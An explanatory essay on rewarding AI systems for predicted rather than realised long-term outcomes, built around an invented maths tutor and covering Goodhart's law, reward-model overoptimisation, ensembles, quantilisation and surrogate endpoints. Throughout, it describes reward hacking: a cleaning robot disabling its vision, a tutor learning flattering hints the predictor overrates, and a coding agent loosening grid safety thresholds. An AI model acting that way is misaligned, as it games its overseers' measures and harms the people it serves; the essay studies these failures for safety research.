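# Forecasts, simulations and leading indicators as substitutes for slow outcome feedback on AI

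## Slow outcomes and the predictors that stand in for them

Developers train many AI systems on feedback. A person or a program scores the system's actions, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. This works well when the score comes quickly, as it does for a computer program that passes or fails its tests. But much of what people want from AI takes far longer to judge. It may take years to learn whether a piece of medical advice, a business plan or a year of schooling was good. Researchers have therefore proposed rewarding AI systems for predicted outcomes, with the prediction coming from an early test result, an expert's expectation, a simulation, a forecasting model or a market price. The system then learns to act in ways that lead to good predictions, which can be wrong.

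### A tutor with a two-year goal

In an invented example, a company builds an AI maths tutor to teach thirteen-year-olds to solve equations, and wants them to still be able to do so without the tutor two years later. Each time a pupil writes something, the tutor faces a situation, x, made up of the exercise, her attempt so far and her record. It then takes an action, a, such as giving a hint, a full worked solution or an easier exercise. The policy is the AI system under training, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions. The realised outcome, Y, is 1 if the pupil passes an unaided test two years later and 0 if she fails. A predictor is anything that estimates Y before the test is taken, and the reward is the number that the training algorithm receives for an action.

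*The Era of Experience*, in a passage quoted by the critical essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of a user who asks for help learning Spanish and a reward function that returns her Spanish exam results. An exam is a stand-in for the real goal, since most people learn Spanish to speak it afterwards.

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning that trains a policy on rewards. The policy assigns a probability to each available action, samples one, and receives a reward. The algorithm then makes that action more likely in similar situations if it earned more than expected, and less likely if it earned less. This cycle repeats many times. If the reward comes only at the end of a long series of actions, the algorithm must also divide the credit among them. The reward determines what the policy learns to do. *We need a field of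 Reward Function Design* illustrates this with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing, which gets better and better at winning if a win earns +1 and a loss −1, but better and better at losing if the two numbers are swapped.

A nearly correct reward can also lead to reward hacking, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so disables its vision. A tutor that earns reward for Friday's quiz scores could drill pupils on the exact questions in the quiz.

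### What the delay costs

Suppose the company updates the tutor every week and wants to reward it for Y itself. The first two-year result will arrive after 104 updates and will measure a version of the tutor that no pupil still uses. Every later result will be just as out of date. The company could instead leave the tutor unchanged until each result arrives, but then it would make five updates in ten years rather than 520.

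The results are noisy as well as late, because other teachers, illness and changes of school can all affect pupils between the hint and the test. If about half of all pupils pass, the company needs roughly 9,800 pupils per version to detect a two-percentage-point rise in the pass rate (at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power). Each pupil may have had thousands of exchanges with the tutor but provides only a single pass or fail.

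Amodei and colleagues discuss a related problem, scalable oversight, in which the designer can evaluate the true objective but cannot afford to do so often. In their example, an office-cleaning robot should throw out candy wrappers and keep stray cellphones, but it can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. Delay is a harder constraint than cost, because a larger budget would let the robot ask the office staff more often but would not produce test results for this year's pupils before the two years are up.

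### The substitution

Instead of Y, the algorithm receives

f(x, a) ≈ E[Y | x, a].

The right-hand side is the expected value of the realised outcome given the situation and the action. For the tutor, it is the probability that this pupil will pass the late test if the tutor gives this hint now. The predictor has to estimate what the action causes, which a plain average over past cases does not do. Weak pupils probably see more worked solutions than strong ones, so in old records worked solutions will be associated with poor results even where they did no harm. The predictor may also use anything observed soon after the action, such as the pupil's next three answers.

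If f were exact, the company would lose nothing by the exchange. The average of E[Y | x, a] over all situations and actions equals the average of Y, so the policy that does best on one does best on the other. The exact predictor would even make the better training signal, because it leaves out luck: the algorithm would see 0.62 where the world eventually delivers a 0 or a 1. Real predictors have an error, e(x, a) = f(x, a) − E[Y | x, a], and so the average reward splits in two:

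average of f = average of Y + average of e.

Training raises the predicted outcome. It can do this by improving the teaching or by shifting it towards hints whose value the predictor overestimates. Over-optimisation is training that keeps raising the predicted outcome after the realised outcome has stopped improving or begun to fall.

### Where the idea comes from

In his essay "Thoughts on reward engineering", the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an overseer who has to assign a reward R(a) to a single action, and he puts long time horizons first in a list of six difficulties. His example is an agent that ought to help advance basic science because the science may one day improve cancer treatment. Christiano doesn't think ordinary reinforcement learning, with human happiness as the reward, would teach the agent to do this, because nobody can train an agent by running it through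 forty-year episodes. The only real approach he sees is a reward that reflects the overseer's expectations about long-term consequences. The overseer then has to predict what will happen and judge how good it would be.

Christiano acknowledges that this makes the reward function more complicated, and that its competence limits the learner's. A tutor trained on a teacher's expectations will not reliably predict which hints have lasting effects better than the teacher does. Christiano accepts this because he sees no alternative. He suggests that better long-term reasoning has to come from training systems to reason well over short periods that humans can oversee, then running that reasoning for longer.

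Another difficulty Christiano lists is measuring an action's small effect on a slow outcome. Suppose an overseer wants to know how one cup of coffee affects Alice's life. She estimates Alice's happiness a year from now with and without the coffee, then subtracts. Both estimates are large and noisy and the true difference is tiny, so the result is nearly all noise. The same problem arises when estimating the effect of one hint out of thousands. Christiano's partial remedy is to have the overseer say which of two actions is better and by how much, in the hope that the overseer's error then depends on the gap between the actions and not on the whole of Alice's year.

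The substitution also appears, in nearly its simplest form, in an early essay on *reward engineering*. For cases where the true objective is available but evaluating it often would take too many resources, the essay proposes training a learner to predict human judgments and using its predictions in place of the real ones.

Alignment researchers later argued over whether myopic training is a handicap or a safeguard. Myopic training rewards a policy only for its next step, so that reward has to reflect any concern for the long run. A critic pointed to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, whose developers only had to recognise a won game. If they had needed to grade every move immediately, they would first have had to understand the point of each move, which the critic thought would have delayed the project by years or decades. A defender replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects,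 because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action, and that developers should not leave that prediction to an agent whose idea of "good" they have no reason to trust.

The critic had already granted part of this by accepting that feedback on plans that run over years or decades must rest on predictions, because waiting takes too long. So the disagreement is about outcomes a week or a month away. A developer can learn more by waiting for these, but waiting also gives the agent time to influence the person who will judge it. David Lindner describes a method on the defender's side in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025). It trains agents myopically on forward-looking human feedback and rewards only plans that humans understand.

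Because the tutor's outcome takes two years to arrive, the company has little choice but to use a predictor. It can revise the reward when results come in after a month or a year, but it still needs the predictor to set a provisional reward today.

### Cheap mistakes, and mistakes nobody can take back

Fast feedback is most useful where mistakes do little harm before developers correct them. Christiano's essay *Low-stakes alignment* calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain. The tutor fits this definition because a bad hint wastes a few minutes, and the company can train away a pattern of bad hints if it notices one.

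In the formal version, ρ is the most that any one decision can matter, T is the number of decisions, and k is the latency, the number of decisions that go by before the system has learned from a given one. The goal is to come within O(ρk√T), or some constant times ρk√T, of the total utility that an aligned model would have achieved. Dividing by T limits the average shortfall per decision to order ρk/√T. This limit shrinks as T grows and is proportional to k.

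Christiano defines k by the time that retraining takes. But if nothing can be learned from a decision until its outcome arrives, k should include that wait too. Going from one-week to two-year feedback would then multiply k by about 104, and the tutor would need 104², or nearly 11,000, times as many decisions to bring the shortfall per decision down to the same level. That figure shouldn't be taken literally, because it comes from an upper bound that has been proved only for convex losses. Neural networks don't meet that condition, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them in practice. Still, the direction seems right, because retraining can fix mistakes only as fast as feedback reveals them. Christiano concedes that the true utilities can't be obtained, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that yield no feedback for years. He aims instead to do as well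 as an aligned model in subjective expectation, which is the kind of expectation a predictor supplies.

None of this applies to irreversible actions. For those, ρ is as large as everything at stake, so the bound guarantees nothing useful. A quick reward does not help either, because retraining after a mistaken forecast comes too late to undo a catastrophe. A forecast might still prevent the action, but it would have to be right about that particular action, not just right on average. Christiano treats catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem and sets them aside.

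Decisions that are each low-stakes can still add up to serious harm. He describes a world with so many safeguards that nothing big can change at once, but which still deteriorates in many small ways that humans do not understand. In the tutor's case, the equivalent would be pupils who get pleasant, over-generous hints for a whole school year and cannot solve an equation alone.

### Scoring the predictor

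The scoring method for probability forecasts determines whether forecasters have an incentive to report honestly. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result. If a forecaster gives a pupil a 0.7 chance of passing, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if she passes and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if she fails.

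To see why the rule is proper, let q be the forecaster's real belief and p its report. The loss it expects is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term is luck, and the report does not affect it. The first term is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. If the forecaster believes the probability is 0.7, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21 and a report of certainty has 0.30. The absolute difference between forecast and result is not a proper score, because it gives the honest report an expected loss of 0.42 and the report of certainty only 0.30, which rewards the forecaster for exaggerating.

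The calculation assumes that q stays fixed when the forecaster gives a forecast, which may not hold once the forecast helps decide what the tutor does. It also requires the actual result, so a forecast about this year's pupils can't be given a Brier score for two years. Checking a long-range forecast therefore involves the same delay that the predictor was meant to remove. In the meantime, the company can score its predictor on pupils who learned equations years ago, because their results already exist, though those pupils learned from human teachers or other software.

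### Six kinds of predictor

The candidates for f differ a good deal in how they work. For the tutor they would be:

- a leading indicator, an early measurement that tends to move with the later outcome, such as an unaided test after one month (statisticians and medical researchers call it a surrogate);
- an overseer, here an experienced teacher who reads the exchange and judges what will stick;
- a user simulator, a model that plays the part of the pupil and sits the late test in her place;
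- a world model, which predicts the next state of the environment from the present state and an action, and which the company would run forward step by step across the two years;
- an AI forecaster, a model that reads the case and reports a probability;
- a market, in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay out on the late test, so that the price serves as the prediction.

Each predictor raises two questions, where its errors come from and whether the policy can exploit them. A predictor that learned from human teachers' lessons was trained on no examples of the hints that only an AI tutor would give, while a teacher's judgment goes wrong for different reasons. If a teacher's ratings are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, for no reason visible in the exchange, this mainly slows training. But if she overrates explanations that sound friendly and confident, the tutor can produce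 more of them. This doesn't require intent, because the training process tries variations and keeps whatever scores well.

Christiano's essay on reward engineering proposes that a reward function is good enough if, whenever two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which one people would prefer. A reward function can meet this standard without capturing everything people want. The same standard can be applied to predictors that stand in for slow outcomes. Because it depends on what the agent knows, a predictor that meets it for this year's AI tutor may fail it for a more capable one.

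## How training selects for a predictor's errors

A predictor that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about the answers a policy ends up giving, because training favours answers that the predictor scores too highly.

### The best of 100 hints

Suppose the tutor drafts 100 hints for a pupil and gives her the one with the highest predicted outcome. A hint's true value, V, is measured on a scale where the drafts follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The predictor's score is S = V + e, where the error e has the same distribution and is independent of V, so it averages zero over all drafts.

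The score S has variance 2, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the winning hint's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.55. Because V and e have equal variance, on average half of any score is true value and half is error. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 1.77. That is better than the average of 0 for a hint picked at random, but only half the predicted gain. With a perfect predictor, the winner's true value would average 2.51.

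Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who takes unbiased estimates at face value and picks the highest should expect the chosen option to be worth less than its estimate. In the paper's simplest case, three options are all worth 0, each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the highest estimate averages 0.85. The gap shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, a pattern that held up when *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation figures. This makes the problem worse for the tutor, whose hints differ little in true value because one hint among thousands makes little difference after two years. If the error's standard deviation were three times that of V, the winning hint would on average score 7.9 and be worth 0.8.

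The textbook correction for this kind of error is to shrink each score towards the average, which here means halving it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this kind of error the easiest version of the problem to beat, since Bayes' rule is enough. Halving every score leaves the ranking unchanged, so the company chooses the same hint but gets an unbiased forecast for it. Shrinkage changes the choice only if the company knows that some scores are less reliable than others, for instance because the predictor has seen few examples of some types of hint.

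### Goodhart's law and its variants

The curse is one case of Goodhart's law, usually given as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four mechanisms behind it, which *Embedded Agency* and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarise. For the tutor they would look like this:

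- Regressional Goodhart: the score and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so selecting for the score also selects for the difference between them, as with the 100 hints.
- Extremal Goodhart: optimisation pushes the policy into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Fuller explanations may have helped in every recorded lesson, but a four-page hint probably won't.
- Causal Goodhart: the score tracks something that goes along with success without causing it. Pupils who ask many questions may do well later because they are interested, and a tutor that prods bored pupils into asking questions would raise the score and nothing else.
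- Adversarial Goodhart: an agent deliberately games the measure, which can extend to tampering with the measurements.

*Embedded Agency* points out that extremal errors are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A predictor can pass every test on ordinary hints but still fail on the hints that training finds.

### Errors with heavy tails

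The calculation for the 100 hints depends on how the error is distributed. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed, while financial returns are heavy-tailed.

Suppose V is still standard normal but the error follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed example. The expected true value of a hint with a given score is then roughly as follows.

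| Predictor's score | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

With the heavy-tailed error, about one hint in a million scores above 100. Such a score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a huge V, so it provides almost no information about V. Above a score of about 3, hints with higher scores have lower V on average.

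Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version. Suppose the error is independent of V, and the company accepts only answers that score above a threshold, which it keeps raising. If the error has a heavy tail (in a slightly stronger sense than the one above) and V's tail is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper bound, the expected true value grows without limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the measure as the sum of goal and error, and finds a similar split. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

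A predictor that reports the tutor's chance of success can't produce a score of 100, because a probability can't exceed 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents this particular failure, but bounding can also do harm. In their example of a stock-trading agent, clipping profits would remove the agent's incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. They also tested two public reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, which suggests but doesn't prove that the errors are too.

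### Errors that repeat

Light tails are not enough if the error depends on the answer. Kwa and colleagues construct a case in which the predictor is unbiased at every level of true value and has no heavy tails. V is standard normal. For mediocre answers, with V between −1 and 1, the error is normal with variance 4, and for all other answers there is no error. A score of 10 then almost certainly belongs to a mediocre answer with a lucky error, because a real V of 10 practically never occurs. However hard the company selects, the expected true value doesn't rise past 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but working through the formula gives 1. Either way the gains stop.)

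Systematic errors do more damage, because a policy can learn to repeat them. Suppose 1% of the untrained tutor's hints warmly praise the pupil's method, the predictor overrates those hints by 3, and praise actually lowers the true value V by 1. The average error across all the untrained tutor's hints is only 0.03, which a routine accuracy check could easily miss. But a hint with praise scores 2 points more than the same hint without it. Reinforcement learning will therefore push the share of praising hints from 1% towards 100%, which raises the average score by almost 2 and lowers the average V by almost 1.

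### The scaling laws for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a policy can be optimised before the true score falls. Human labels were too expensive for so many measurements, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it and used 90% of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

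They used two methods of optimisation: best-of-n selection, as with the 100 hints, and reinforcement learning. To measure how far the policy had moved, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(a)/π₀(a)) over the new policy's answers, where π₀ is the starting policy. Its unit is the nat. Best-of-n has a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they fitted these curves to the gold score R, set to zero at the start:

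best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. Each curve rises, peaks and falls. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d* = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000.

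Larger proxies gave a smaller β, which made the decline gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence. Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because under such noise the true score always rises with the proxy score, though more slowly. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, as policies moved away from the answers the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues, who had found light tails in similar models, suspected that error and true value were not independent, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' explanation.

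Later work has mostly confirmed the shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, though a quadratic in d fits about as well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

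The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K the allowed divergence, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in true reward is at most

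σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The reasoning is similar to that for the 100 hints. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about the other answers, so no policy can do better on average than the best relevant answer among those compared. The safe divergence therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in √(log M) explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, far more than curves in M or √M, though for the smallest proxy a curve in log M did equally well. They selected or reweighted finished answers and did not train a policy, so applying the result to reinforcement learning is still an extrapolation. If it carries over to the tutor, it's discouraging, because doubling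 the comparisons based on two-year results from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise √(log M) by only about 4%.

All these gold models gave their labels immediately, and those labels may differ from what people want. The experiments therefore show what happens when a policy exploits a predictor, but they don't cover cases where the true outcome is known only two years later.

### Ensembles and pessimism

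One remedy is to train several predictors and use their average score, or more cautiously their lowest. This helps with errors that the predictors don't share. Averaging four predictors with fully independent errors would raise the value of the top-scoring hint out of 100 from 1.77 to 2.24. But if half of each predictor's error variance is common to all of them, averaging four gives 1.97, and no number of predictors can give more than 2.05.

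Predictors trained on the same data will probably make many of the same errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles of reward models trained on human preferences and found that they reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. Several hacks got past every model in the ensemble. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), training a model on the judgments of several evaluator models instead of one made its reward curve smoother, but the reward still kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found no significant gain from averaging small reward models from successive rounds of training over using only the latest. Averaging and taking the lowest score both worked much better with larger reward models.

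An ensemble multiplies the computation needed for each reward. Taking the lowest score also penalizes unfamiliar hints, because predictors disagree most about them, and some of those hints will be the new teaching methods that the company hoped an AI tutor would discover. If every predictor overrates the praise in the earlier example, the lowest score will overrate it too.

### Limits on drift

Developers also commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the tutor maximises f − λ · KL. The penalty keeps the tutor's hints close to the kind the predictor has seen. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at a given divergence, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

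When errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can also get around a limit on divergence by very rarely giving answers with extremely high rewards. Suppose the reward itself follows the t-distribution used earlier for the error. A policy that behaves normally 99.9% of the time, and otherwise gives answers that score above 10,000, raises its average reward by at least 10. Its divergence is only about 0.02 nats, and its true value barely changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that under any heavy-tailed reward, some policy can get arbitrarily high reward at arbitrarily small divergence. They didn't find such a policy in practice. When they searched for high-scoring strings against one of the public reward models, the strings were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would have added over 13 nats of divergence and raised the reward by less than 0.03.

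Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a broader case for limiting optimisation. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward for outcomes ends in catastrophe unless the designer has supplied a great deal of information about what people want. In their example, a coding agent that runs an energy grid and earns reward for few outages loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns. A designer can patch that failure once someone notices it, but there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance. Moderate optimisation of the same kind of reward can still beat doing nothing, which they call Goldilocks' law.

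How much information is needed depends heavily on the inputs. The lower bound is a factor that grows with the difficulty of singling out a safe outcome, divided by the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the term that describes optimising an arbitrary objective, and a highest chance of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the requirement stays very large, but a reward model that generalises well might need much less information.

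In practice, it is hard to know when to stop optimising against a predictor. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-n selection must eventually make results worse, and shows that tuning the amount of selection beats plain best-of-n. But the company would need true outcomes to find the best amount for the tutor. Stopping early also gives up real improvements along with false ones. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects that limiting optimisation will reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

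### Quantilisation

A quantiliser chooses at random from the top share q of a base distribution instead of choosing the best answer. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a closed-form definition. Leaving ties aside, an answer x in the top share gets probability P(x)/q, where P(x) is its probability under the base distribution, and every other answer gets zero. No answer is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the same limit applies to any kind of harm, whatever errors the predictor makes.

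With normal errors, choosing from the top 1% of hints gives an expected true value of 1.88, slightly better than choosing the best of 100. But the guarantee then allows a hundredfold increase in hints with praise, which made up 1% of the base distribution, so they could make up all of the tutor's hints. Choosing from the top 10% limits them to 10% but lowers the expected value to 1.24.

The guarantee also depends on the base distribution. If human teachers' hints already do slow, unnoticed harm, a quantiliser may do ten times as much. This factor compounds over a lesson. If the tutor chooses each hint from the top 10%, a particular sequence of six hints can become a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

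### Relabelling, and the lag of correction

Ensembles, drift limits and quantilisation limit the effect of a predictor's errors without correcting them. To correct them, the company can observe what happened to pupils who received the trained tutor's hints, add those results to the data, retrain the predictor and continue training the tutor. If the predictor had overestimated how much praise helps, the new data would include many praised pupils who failed. This process still misses anything that the outcome measure leaves out.

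Gao and colleagues extended their formula to this procedure. They assumed that α and β stay the same and that the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with fresh labels for each. Under these assumptions, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The α term doesn't change, so relabelling doesn't reduce regressional Goodhart.

Wolf and colleagues ran the procedure for four rounds on small language models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. After one round, heavily optimised policies had gold scores below zero. In later rounds, scores stayed positive even far from the starting policy. The best results came from training the reward model on all the data collected so far and restarting the policy from its original version each round. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

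Their gold model could label new answers at any time. The tutor's labels take two years, so four rounds would take about eight years. If the company keeps training in the meantime, the policy moves away from the data the predictor was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose each weekly update adds 0.1 to d and the true value peaks at d = 5. With these invented numbers, the reinforcement-learning formula gives the following course.

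The tutor is at its best in week 50. By week 104 it has lost about 44% of its gain, though the predicted outcome may still be rising. The first two-year results arrive that week, but they come from the untrained tutor of week 0, whose hints the predictor already rated accurately. Results from the week-50 tutor arrive in week 154, when d is 15.4 and the current tutor is worse than the untrained one. Results that show the decline arrive even later.

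The company can avoid this by training more slowly. To keep the current tutor within a distance of 1 of the latest version with known results, it could add only about 0.01 to d each week, a tenth of the original speed. If the company trains faster and discovers the problem late, further training from that point may not fix it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, policies that had over-optimised badly seldom recovered, even with a better reward model. The safest option was to return to the starting policy, which for the tutor would mean discarding three years of updates.

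## Early measurements in place of late outcomes

The company could avoid much of the wait by giving each pupil an unaided test after one month and rewarding the tutor for the score. Medical researchers have long faced the same choice, and in cancer trials they often measure whether tumours shrink because it can take years to learn whether patients live longer. Statisticians have worked out when an early measure like this, called a surrogate, leads to the right conclusion about a treatment.

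### Prentice's criterion

The biostatistician Ross Prentice set out the best-known condition in 1989. As *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects* (2020) explains, he wanted a test for an effect on the surrogate to double as a valid test for an effect on the outcome. His criterion is that, among people with the same surrogate value, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. With W for the treatment, S for the surrogate, Y for the late outcome and X for each person's background,

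P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X).

Suppose some pupils get a new style of hint and others get the old one. Two pupils with the same record and the same score on the one-month test must have the same chance of passing the late test, whichever hints they got.

The criterion fails if the hints affect the late result in a way the early test misses, such as by changing a pupil's willingness to try hard problems alone. It also fails if something unobserved affects both results, even when the company assigns the hints at random. Suppose the new hints raise early scores, and help from parents raises both early and late scores. Among pupils who scored 7 out of 10, those with the old hints probably had more help at home, because they reached 7 without the better hints. They will tend to do better two years later, so the style of hint helps predict the late result even among pupils with the same early score.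 Both problems can occur even when early and late scores are strongly correlated.

### The surrogate index

One test is unlikely to capture everything that lasts. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into a single prediction of the late outcome. For the tutor, their method would work as follows:

1. Find old data that contain both the early measurements and the late outcome. Records of former pupils would do, even if nobody noted how they were taught.
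2. Fit a model that predicts the late outcome from the early measurements and the pupils' backgrounds. The model's prediction is the surrogate index.
3. Run an experiment with the new hints, take the same early measurements, and calculate the index for every pupil.
4. Subtract the average index of the pupils with old hints from that of the pupils with new hints.

If the model is linear, this means multiplying the effect on each measurement by its weight and adding the results. Suppose that in the old data, each extra point on the one-month test adds 4 percentage points to the predicted chance of passing the late test, and each extra problem a pupil tries alone per week adds 2. If the new hints raise test scores by 1 point but reduce the number of problems pupils try alone by 1.5 a week, the estimated effect is 4 × 1 − 2 × 1.5, or 1 percentage point, a smaller gain than the test score alone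 would have suggested.

The estimate equals the true average effect under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the company assigns the hints at random, or at least for reasons that it has recorded and can adjust for.
- Surrogacy: the early measurements, taken together, satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: a given set of early measurements predicts the same late outcome in the old data as in the new experiment.

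A World Bank blog post gives an example of doubtful comparability, in which a researcher measures the short-term effects of job training in Guatemala but uses Mexican records to link short-term and long-term employment.

The two datasets cannot be used to test these assumptions, because neither contains both the treatment and the late outcome. Adding measurements makes surrogacy more plausible, since fewer effects can bypass all of them. Athey and colleagues also derive how large the error is when surrogacy fails. If half the pupils get the new hints and it is barely possible to tell from the early measurements which pupils got them, the index misses nearly all of any effect that bypasses those measurements.

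### A test on job training

Athey and colleagues tested the index on Greater Avenues to Independence, a 1980s Californian programme that helped welfare recipients find work. A randomised trial in Riverside offered the programme to 4,405 people and kept 1,040 as a control group. Over the next 36 quarters, or nine years, the programme raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points.

To find out how early the index would have shown this, Athey and colleagues set aside Riverside's later results. They fitted the index on 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, without using data on who had taken part in the programme there. They then predicted the nine-year effect in Riverside from its early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments, and compared that prediction with one that assumed the average effect so far would continue.

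| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded, so after six quarters the average effect to date was nearly twice the true figure. The index was close to the true figure by then. For earnings, it predicted a gain of $239 per quarter, and the true gain was $249.

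With one quarter of data, however, the index gave an estimate of 1.1 points, far from 6.4, with a standard error of only 0.3. The standard error covers sampling noise and leaves out any error from a failed assumption. Athey and colleagues had the full data, so they could check surrogacy directly. With three or fewer quarters of data, participation in the programme still predicted long-term employment among people with the same early records, so Prentice's criterion failed. Someone using the index before the long-term outcomes were known would have had to wait nine years to run that check.

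The job-training test was also easier than the tutor's problem because its outcome, average employment over all 36 quarters, already included the first six quarters. A one-month maths test is not part of a test taken two years later. Athey and colleagues suggest building a library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies, but the company has no such library for AI tutors.

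### The surrogate paradox

A treatment can improve a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes and still make the outcome worse. This is called the surrogate paradox, and its best-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST).

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors therefore prescribed drugs that suppress extra beats, expecting to save lives. To test this, CAST first gave patients a drug and checked whether it suppressed their extra beats. Only patients whose extra beats fell sharply entered the main trial, which randomly assigned them to continue the drug or take a placebo. So the surrogate had already improved in everyone who stayed on the drug.

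Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1991. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs suppressed the extra beats but could also cause fatal heart rhythm disturbances, which the count of extra beats did not capture. A surrogate index fitted to the records of untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths on the drugs than on placebo.

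Something similar could happen with the tutor if giving pupils full worked solutions raised their scores after a month but left them less used to starting a problem alone.

### Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products a user sees next. Online platforms want users to stay for months or years, but most of their experiments last two weeks or less, so they rely on clicks, likes and return visits. The surrogate paradox can occur here too. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes how a change could raise short-term engagement and lower long-term retention.

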